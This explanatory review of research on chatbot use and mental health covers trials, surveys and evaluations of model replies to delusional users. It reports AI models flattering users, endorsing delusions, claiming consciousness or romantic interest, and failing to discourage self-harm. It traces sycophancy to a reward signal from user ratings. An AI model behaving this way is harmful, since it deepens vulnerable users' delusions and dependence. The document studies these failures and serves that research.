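As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, and trained an extra list of numbers called a steering vector. The training data consisted of pairs of replies, one warm and relationship-seeking and the other formal and distant. Training adjusted the vector until adding it to the activations made the warm reply more likely, while subtracting it made the distant reply more likely. In the trial, the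 researchers applied the vector at one layer:

*new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector*

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose of relationship-seeking behavior. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it strongly seeks a relationship, and at −1 it avoids one. The trial also used −0.5 and 0.5.

Written instructions can also make a model warmer, but users can undo the effect by asking the model to behave differently. When simulated users tried this, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points.

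The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the value of λ, whether the conversations were emotional or political, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished. A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single conversation and surveyed them again about a month later.

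#### A peak at a moderate dose

People found the model most engaging, and became most attached to it, when λ was 0.5. The researchers described this with a curve:

*predicted rating = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³*

For engagement and attachment, *b* is positive while *c* and *d* are negative. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 doubles the *b* term but multiplies the *c* term by four and the *d* term by eight, so the curve turns downward. Making a very warm chatbot slightly cooler could therefore increase attachment to it. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because there were only five doses. Kirk and colleagues also had an AI model rate 100 chatbots on the same scale, and the median chatbot released in 2025 scored 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

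#### Less enjoyment but more attachment

The researchers borrowed addiction research's distinction between liking something and wanting it. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models had fallen and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen.

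Wanting changed in the other direction. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Over the month, these ratings averaged about six points higher with the relationship-seeking models and rose faster. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so the end of the study may partly explain it.

About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11. Kirk and colleagues call the figures of 23 and 11 the "number needed to harm", but the pattern is based on trends in people's ratings and isn't a diagnosis of dependence.

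Relationship-seeking models also made people more inclined to believe that AI is truly conscious, a belief that often appears in AI-associated delusions. After a month, the difference was about five points out of 100, though most participants still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no significant effect on this belief. Whether the model remembered earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, though participants clearly noticed when it did.

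#### No change in well-being

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). It also had no detectable effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, a month earlier. Emotional conversations may therefore have lacked a benefit that political ones provided, rather than doing harm. The comparison with the one-conversation group is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

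The trial also provides little evidence about heavy use. Twenty ten-minute conversations add up to less than three and a half hours, which Torres could spend talking to a chatbot in a single afternoon. Because the researchers fixed the schedule, a warmer model could not harm people by keeping them up all night. But people who used the relationship-seeking models said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, so those models might well lead to longer use in ordinary life.

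Warmth and sycophancy are also hard to separate here. The steered model's sycophancy score rose from 36.9% when λ was −1.5 to 88.6% when λ was 1.5, so some of the effects on attachment may come from the model agreeing with users.

### Comparing chatbot use with something else

Later experiments had the comparison groups that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial lasted 21 days, included 183 people, and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. If the groups were about equal in size, the trial had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.4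 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues in which first-year students who texted with a randomly chosen peer became less lonely, but those who texted daily with a chatbot designed as an "ideal friend" did not. The chatbot did not make the students lonelier, but someone who chose it over a new acquaintance could miss out on that benefit.

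In the experiment that comes closest to testing the amount of use, people who gave up AI for two weeks were slightly less lonely. Together, these trials suggest that ordinary use has at most a small average effect on loneliness, but none assigned people to talk to a chatbot for many hours a day.

### Daily use and depression

Surveys can reach heavier users than experiments that assign participants' hours of use. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025, of whom 10.3% used AI at least daily. Participants completed the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27.

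Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it every day scored 1.08 points higher for depression, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender, education and income. We would expect the second figure to be larger if more use simply meant more depression, although the margins of error overlap.

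Daily users also had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. Among people who used AI less than daily, about 26 in 100 had such symptoms, and raising the odds by 29% takes this to about 31 in 100. If the whole difference were causal, daily use would account for only about five extra people in every 100.

Personal use was significantly linked to depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. Personal conversations may be more harmful than help with a spreadsheet. Reverse causation would produce the same result, though, because people who feel low can choose to talk to a chatbot at home, while employers usually decide whether people need AI at work. The link was significant only among adults aged 25 to 64.

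Adjusting for social media use did not change the link between AI use and depression, which suggests that the link doesn't simply reflect time spent online. But the survey measured AI use and depression at the same time and did not account for earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Perlis and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither causing the other.

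#### Following the same people over time

The same team then looked for a causal effect in earlier data. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used target trial emulation, in which researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, then look in existing data for people who resemble its participants. They give some of these people more weight so that the groups start out similar in recorded characteristics. In this study, one group used AI at least several times a week and the other used it less.

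At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). The data fit well with a small benefit, no effect or a small harm, but poorly with a one-point rise like the one in the survey. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, the researchers concluded that the earlier association may have come from confounding.

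This study is better evidence about the direction of causation than the survey, but only 16.3% of the 19,099 people assessed at the start returned. If frequent users who became depressed were especially likely to drop out, the study would have missed the harm. The data also end in January 2025, before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so they can't rule out an effect of later models.

The average could also hide severe harm to a few people, as it could in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots. The researchers found no sign that the effect varied between people, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out such variation.

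### Does loneliness come before use or after it?

The evidence for a cycle is stronger in studies of loneliness. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

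People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. These results relied on a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected.

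The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. The study of teenagers described earlier also supports this, since anxiety and depression predicted later dependence but not the reverse. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

Even when heavy use comes before distress, it isn't necessarily the cause. Someone who is steadily losing touch with friends might use a chatbot more and then feel lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect.

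#### A year with AI companions

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start later relied on them more for companionship and told the chatbots more about themselves. People who had mainly wanted companionship at the start later used chatbots more intensively. Seeking companionship and using chatbots intensively may therefore reinforce each other.

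Use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later. The researchers did find an indirect link, in which intensive users tended to remain intensive users, spent less time with other people in person, and had lower well-being. This link was very small. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity at follow-up corresponded to 0.17 standard deviations less contact with people, and each standard deviation of contact corresponded to about 0.14 of well-being:

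*−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations*

The study is also weaker evidence about the direction of causation than its length suggests, because later chatbot use, contact with people and later well-being were all measured in the second survey. The researchers assumed that chatbot use reduces contact and that less contact reduces well-being, but someone who has become depressed might stop seeing friends and talk to a chatbot instead. A third survey could have helped test which changes came first.

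### What counts as heavy use?

These studies use the word "use" for quite different things:

| Study | What it counted | Who decided the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Total time over 28 days | Participants, above a daily minimum |
| Kirk and colleagues | Regular short conversations over a month | Researchers |
| Perlis and colleagues, survey | How often people used AI | Participants |
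| Folk and Dunn | How often people used chatbots socially | Participants |
| Zhang and colleagues | How much chatbots were part of daily life, plus companionship and self-disclosure | Participants |

How often someone uses a chatbot is a poor measure of how much time they spend on it. A person who asks six short questions about recipes each day uses it "several times a day", but can spend less time on it than a person who uses it once a week, from midnight to dawn every Saturday. How long someone has been using chatbots is a separate measure, and in the Character.AI study it did not predict how intensively people used them a year later.

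Whether a study finds a link can depend on how it measures use. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* surveyed 952 people with a questionnaire about distressing psychosis-like experiences. People who had used generative AI scored 13.90 on average and people who never had scored 13.05, not a significant difference. But people who used it several times a day scored 21.75, compared with 12.71 among less frequent users. This addresses delusions more directly than a study of loneliness does, but it is a single survey, and people who already have strange experiences may ask a chatbot about them.

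The purpose of use also matters. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, the overall frequency of AI use had almost no link to depressive symptoms, but this result hid small differences between uses. Students who used AI to search for information or translate text had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for writing help, programming or companionship had slightly more.

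*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't. But among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier, even after adjustment for how often they used it. A study that doesn't separate using AI for company from depending on it emotionally could miss this difference. It might also matter whether people choose what they talk about. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) concluded this from a four-week trial that assigned some people personal topics and let others talk about anything.

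Session length may be the most important measure for delusional spirals, but it is easily hidden by total hours of use. Two people could each spend seven hours a week with a chatbot, one for an hour every evening and the other in a single night. The second person loses a night's sleep and has no break when a friend might question their ideas. Earlier claims also build up in the long conversation, which can change how the model replies.

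## Do model version and conversation length change how chatbots respond to delusions?

Researchers can give a chatbot a delusional conversation and grade what it writes next. This lets them test how much a long conversation changes a model's replies and whether newer models respond better. The method puts nobody at risk, but it doesn't measure what happens to users.

The simplest test sends the chatbot a single message, such as a claim that the user's reflection is an evil being. This is easy to run and gives every model the same input, but it leaves out the gradual build-up seen in most real cases. A second design includes that build-up by using a longer conversation with an invented user. Some researchers write all the user's messages in advance, while others have another AI model play the user and react to each reply. A third design replays a real conversation up to a chosen point and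 has the model write what comes next.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The conversations came from the chat logs that researchers had earlier searched for delusional spirals. The team cut them into passages of up to 20 messages and selected 589 conversation histories, comprising 12,591 messages. Each test then ran as follows:

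1. The model receives a passage up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply.
2. A judge, the AI model GPT-5.1, scores from 0 to 10 how clearly the reply shows a particular behaviour. The reply counts if its score reaches a cutoff.
3. The researchers discard the reply and give the model the original passage up to the user's next message, including what the original chatbot said.

The judge looked for 16 behaviours in five groups: sycophancy, delusional replies, claims about a relationship with the user, facilitating harm and discouraging harm. Delusional replies were those that endorsed a delusion, claimed sentience, claimed abilities the chatbot lacks or discussed metaphysical themes. On messages that people had also labelled, the judge agreed with the majority label about 80% of the time (kappa 0.51), so small differences between models mean little.

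Among OpenAI's models, delusional replies became more common and then much rarer. The rate was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), about 50% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). The 15.6% makes GPT-5.4 look worse than it was, because most of it comes from metaphysical themes, which a chatbot can discuss without confirming anything false. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of replies, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o.

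Other companies' models gave less consistent results. Each percentage below comes from passages that the researchers had chosen for that behaviour:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
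| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 53.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 51.2% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |

The newer version of Google's larger model, Gemini Pro, endorsed delusions less often than the older version, but the newer version of the smaller Flash-Lite did so more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as likely to endorse a delusion as the smaller Haiku 4.5, but three times as likely to express romantic interest. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, seldom endorsed delusions but hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so a model that rarely endorses delusions can still be unsafe in other ways.

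Letting a model reason for longer before replying made little difference. The researchers could read the reasoning of a larger Qwen model, which often treated the conversation as fiction. When one user wanted to travel the world telling people about the AI's "inception", the model reasoned that it shouldn't claim real sentience but could be "alive" within the story. It then told her this was the mission it was born for. She may not have known that the model was treating her plan as fiction.

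### How much of the improvement comes from choosing bad passages?

In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies counted as delusional. Setting that beside GPT-5.4's 15.6% suggests a fall of more than 70 points. But GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and when the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same passages, its rate was only 50.3%. We can split the fall in two:

*original transcripts to GPT-4o rerun: 86.2 − 50.3 = 35.9 points*

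*GPT-4o rerun to GPT-5.4: 50.3 − 15.6 = 34.7 points*

About half of the apparent improvement therefore appears without any newer model.

The main reason is probably how the researchers chose the passages. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same message well one time and badly the next. Suppose a chatbot gives a delusional reply half the time, whatever the user writes. Researchers collect 1,000 of its replies and keep only the 500 that are delusional. If they then rerun the unchanged chatbot on the messages that led to those 500 replies, only about half of the new replies will be delusional.

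Moore and colleagues selected passages in a similar way. For each behaviour, they started with the 10% of passages in which it was most common, and lowered this threshold when the behaviour was rare. They checked by hand that each passage showed the behaviour. Because they had selected passages this way, they expected GPT-4o to do better on the rerun.

But selection may not explain all of the 35.9 points. The logs don't identify the model behind 26% of the passages, and about 8% came from GPT-5. The people in the study may also have used different versions of GPT-4o from the one in the rerun. ChatGPT gave the model instructions and sometimes memories of other chats. The rerun left these out, along with anything said before the passage began. If this missing context made GPT-4o more likely to endorse delusions, the rerun would understate how often it did so with these users.

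The 34.7-point difference is better evidence that the models differ, because both received the same passages under the same conditions. Its 95% confidence interval is 27.7 to 41.6 points, and leaving out any one participant did not change its direction. But the comparison may still favour GPT-5.4, because the passages come mostly from conversations in which GPT-4o went wrong. They are a poor guide to any situations in which only GPT-5.4 would go wrong. Finding those situations would require logs from people harmed by GPT-5.4.

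### What earlier messages do to the next reply

The researchers also tested conversation length, but only with GPT-5.4. When they added the 350 messages that came before a passage, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The passages for this behaviour came from only six people. The longer test could include only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages, so part of the increase may come from the change in which conversations were tested. The judge also scored every reply in a passage, so some "failures" may be replies to messages about something else.

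A long delusional conversation contains more delusional replies for the model to imitate, which could explain the effect of length. The researchers adjusted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each extra 100 messages still raised GPT-5.4's delusional replies by about four points and its claims about a relationship by about six, and lowered its discouragement of harm by about four. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy.

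Models also become less reliable over several turns even when the user isn't deluded. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models medical questions and spread the possible answers over several messages. On average, accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions fell by up to 30%. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested three models in long mental health conversations and suspect that the models' safety limits wear down as the models try to comfort the user.

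#### When a longer conversation makes the reply safer

The opposite can also happen. *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, by Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, tested five models using a conversation that one of the researchers had held with GPT-5 in September 2025. The researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of "glitches".

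The researchers gave each model a worrying message from Lee on its own, after the first 50 turns, or after all 116. They used 12 such messages, such as ones about stopping his medication or cutting off his family. Human raters who didn't know which model had replied scored each answer from 0 to 3 for risk and safety.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08 over the whole conversation. Grok 4.1 Fast's risk score was 1.65 even with no earlier conversation. But GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 over the first 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79. Both models often treated what Lee had said earlier as a reason for concern about him, and apologised for going along with his ideas.

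The longer conversation changed how Gemini responded to Lee's message about his medication. When the message arrived on its own, Gemini warned that seeing patterns others miss can be a sign of an approaching crisis. After 50 turns, it still gave him the sound advice to keep taking the medication, but it confirmed his delusion by saying the drugs would protect his ability to catalogue glitches.

These results seem to conflict with DelusionEval, in which a longer conversation made the later model GPT-5.4 less safe. The amount of evidence each test started with may explain the difference. Lee's message on its own gave a model little evidence that he was ill, and the first 50 turns added a great deal. The passages in DelusionEval usually contained plenty of evidence already, so another 350 messages may have given the model more to imitate than new reasons for concern. Claude may show a similar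 effect, because its safety score slipped to 2.47 after the full 116 turns. To test this, researchers would have to give the same model the same final message after conversations of many different lengths.

The study is small. Each model answered each message once at each length, and every conversation was about Lee. But because the final message stayed the same, any change in the reply came from the earlier conversation or from chance.

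The raters also scored praise separately from acceptance of Lee's delusion. Praise was uncommon, sometimes appeared in safe replies, and was absent from several of the most harmful ones. The riskier models often simply replied as if the simulation were real. This study suggests that flattery alone matters little, but sycophancy was central to the risky replies if the term includes unwarranted agreement.

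### Noticing a delusion and doing something about it

For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues sent 15 models the same 30 scripted messages, one for each day of a month. The user starts out stressed by work and curious about online tracking, then sleeps badly, becomes isolated and suspects that technology is influencing his friends and family. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat this as a possible mental health problem.

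Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility of a mental health problem on day 3, when the user had only lost sleep over the idea that his devices were watching him. It immediately advised him to stop talking to it and seek help, which the researchers consider premature. GPT-4o first raised the possibility on day 22, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant raised it on day 7 and consistently treated his beliefs as a mental health problem from day 21, but never suggested he spend less time with the chatbot, even though AI had become part of his delusion.

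The script doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of worsening symptoms. By day 22, GPT-4o had more conversation to read and the user was writing stranger things, so either could have prompted the change. Each model also went through the script only once, so the exact days could differ in another run.

Claude Sonnet 4 did far better in an earlier test. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which the user develops a delusion and then wants help acting on it. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest of the eight. On average, it suggested outside help in 4.56 of the six replies scored for such suggestions, while GPT-4o averaged 1.75 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.69.

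The two tests require different skills. In the 12-turn test, the user soon proposes doing something harmful. In the 30-day test, many of the user's messages are questions with factual answers, such as whether companies can track people. A model can answer each one correctly without noticing where the questions are leading. Results from the 12-turn test hint at the same problem. Each story had an openly delusional version and a subtler one, and models confirmed more delusions and offered less help in the subtler versions.

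Even a model that notices distress may not act on it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), by Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, compared simulated conversations in which the user was distressed with matching ones in which the user was also deluded. The models detected the distress about equally well in both. When it was mild, the odds of a safety intervention were 1.62 times as high if the user was deluded. When the distress was more severe and involved harm, that ratio shrank by a factor of 0.39:

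*1.62 × 0.39 ≈ 0.63*

In severe cases, where help mattered most, a delusion lowered the odds of an intervention by more than a third on average, but the effect varied widely between models. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, intervened in 8.3% of the severe cases with a delusion and 37.2% of those without one, while the commercial models tended to intervene earlier when the user was deluded.

#### Simulated users who react

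A scripted user sends the same next message whatever the chatbot replies. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user instead. It imitated real Reddit users based on five of their posts. Some had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, while a comparison group had never posted about mental health. Each simulated user talked to GPT-5 or one of two smaller models for 34 turns.

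A separate program estimated how closely each message resembled posts from the mental health forums. This estimate, called the "DelusionScore", rose during conversations with simulated users from the first group, but stayed level or fell in the comparison group. When the researchers adapted the chatbot's replies to the user's current score, the rise was much smaller, which suggests the replies contributed to it.

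The score is only a rough measure of delusion because some of the forums are about feeling detached from oneself or excessive daydreaming, which people can describe without believing anything false. The simulated users may also have behaved differently from the real ones. A language model imitating five posts about paranoia may keep returning to the subject for 34 turns, when the person who wrote them might have changed the subject or ended the conversation.

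### Different behaviour under the same name

A model's name doesn't fully determine how it behaves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection that software developers use. They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each and graded every reply. Another AI model played the user, and for the website tests research assistants copied each message across by hand.

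On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour (including sycophancy, escalation and reinforcing delusions) as GPT-5. GPT-4o was nearly twice as bad through the API as on the website. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. GPT-5 was slightly better through the API. OpenAI says the API versions match those in ChatGPT, but the website can add instructions and filters. DelusionEval and Lee's study both used an API, so their scores may not match what people saw in the apps.

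An average over a whole conversation can mislead. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less often, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A five-turn test could have made GPT-4o look more careful than GPT-5.

The researchers then compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with results from August for the same 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as protective behaviour, but by October protective behaviour was more common by a similar margin. The model's name had not changed, so a study that reports only "GPT-5" could be describing either version.

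### What the companies report

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025, which may explain the reversal. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* says that the update reduced replies falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the share of replies that met those standards in tests:

| Subject of the conversation | August version of GPT-5 | October version of GPT-5 |
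|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

These figures come from automated grading against rules that OpenAI wrote. According to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, the mental health test used more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were challenging, so 27% doesn't describe ordinary use in August. If OpenAI picked conversations that the August version had handled badly, part of the improvement would come from selection, as in DelusionEval. Outside experts who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found a smaller difference, with GPT-5 giving 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers.

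The independent tests found a change in the same direction, but they also found faults that the company's percentages don't show. A reply can follow the rules for an emergency and still praise the user for being perceptive. Kirgis and colleagues still counted nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply from GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards work less well in long conversations. It later tested this weakness with long simulated conversations about self-harm and reported 99% compliance. But DelusionEval, which used real conversations and a different definition of failure, found a high failure rate for GPT-5.4.

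Anthropic reports both progress and setbacks in its 2026 models. It says sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 since Sonnet 4.6, but discouraging or moralising replies had become slightly more common. In Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the instructions the models receive on its own website, but other software that uses the models doesn't necessarily include those instructions. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports mixed safety results, and better handling of harm with the website's instructions in place.

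### Why length and model version are not rival causes

The conversation with Lee shows why we can't say in general how much harm comes from long use and how much from the model. These are the average risk scores for two of OpenAI's models:

| | No earlier conversation | After 50 turns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 1.50 | +0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | −0.29 |
| Difference between the models | 0.44 | 1.46 | |

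Longer conversations made GPT-4o's replies riskier and GPT-5.2's slightly safer. The choice of model mattered more than three times as much after 50 turns as at the start.

A study of usage intensity could easily miss this. If half of the heavy users had GPT-4o and half had GPT-5.2, the average rise over the first 50 turns would be only 0.22, and the researchers might conclude that long conversations hardly matter. Researchers who compared the two models using single messages would see less than a third of the difference between them.

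### From a better reply to a better outcome

None of these tests shows how many people a safer model would protect. In DelusionEval, a model can disagree with the user at the third message, but at the fourth it is given the original transcript, in which the old chatbot agreed. A real conversation might have changed course after the disagreement, so the test could make a model look worse than it would be in practice. The test also leaves out memory from other chats. That memory could make a model's responses worse or help it notice that someone is deteriorating.

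Simulated users can respond to disagreement, but not necessarily as an ill person would. In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user finally accepted GPT-5's advice to call a crisis line, then reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while apparently still typing. GPT-5 responded positively throughout. A person who believed that doctors were part of a conspiracy might have closed the chat when GPT-5 first mentioned a crisis line.

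We also don't know which kind of safe reply works best. Nicholls and colleagues note that GPT-5.2's long, list-like answers could seem cold, while Claude's warm replies might deepen the dependence they were meant to reduce. They also worry that a chatbot that suddenly rejects ideas it helped to build may leave the user feeling abandoned. Allan Brooks began to have suicidal thoughts after ChatGPT admitted that his discovery was false, a reply that graders would probably have marked as safe.

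## Did particular model updates cause harm?

If some versions of a chatbot respond to delusions much worse than others, people's mental health might change when a company replaces one version with another. Researchers can treat the replacement as a natural experiment, an event that changes the chatbot people use for reasons unrelated to their health. An update reaches lonely and sociable users on the same day, so studying it avoids much of the confounding that weakens comparisons between heavy and light users. But other events around the same time can still distort the result. The obvious update to study is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

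### How the April update became sycophantic

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates GPT-4o. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it trained the model with several reward signals, which score the model's answers. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

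Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If *w* is the weight of the users' ratings, the combined scores are:

*honest reply: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w*

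*flattering reply: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w*

The honest reply scores higher when *w* is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed. A small change in *w* can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before launch. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

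The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Nobody had the update for much more than five days. OpenAI says the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour can raise mental health concerns. It doesn't say whether anyone was harmed.

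### The version that OpenAI restored

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The April update, known inside the company as "HH", was one of several candidates. Four employees said users in the trial preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking.

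The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy.

The version that replaced HH matters more for judging harm. OpenAI went back to "GG", a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, company leaders had begun receiving strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Since GG came out only late that month, some of these people may have been using an earlier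 version.

The rollback therefore replaced a very sycophantic model with a somewhat less sycophantic one. If delusions continued at the same rate in May, this would not show that sycophancy is harmless. For example, Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025, after the rollback, so HH can't have started his delusion. But GPT-4o's general tendency to agree could have contributed.

GPT-4o's sycophancy probably came from more than one update. The Decoder reports that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to train updates to the model. If users often prefer agreement, this training would have pushed GPT-4o towards sycophancy well before OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal.

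#### What the lawsuits allege about GPT-4o's launch

Several plaintiffs trace the harm to GPT-4o's first release. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that Sam Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of safety testing into a week. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* describes earlier complaints alleging that he did this to launch on 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a rival model. No court has ruled on these allegations. Even if true, they could explain how OpenAI missed a fault in the model, but they wouldn't show that the fault injured anyone.

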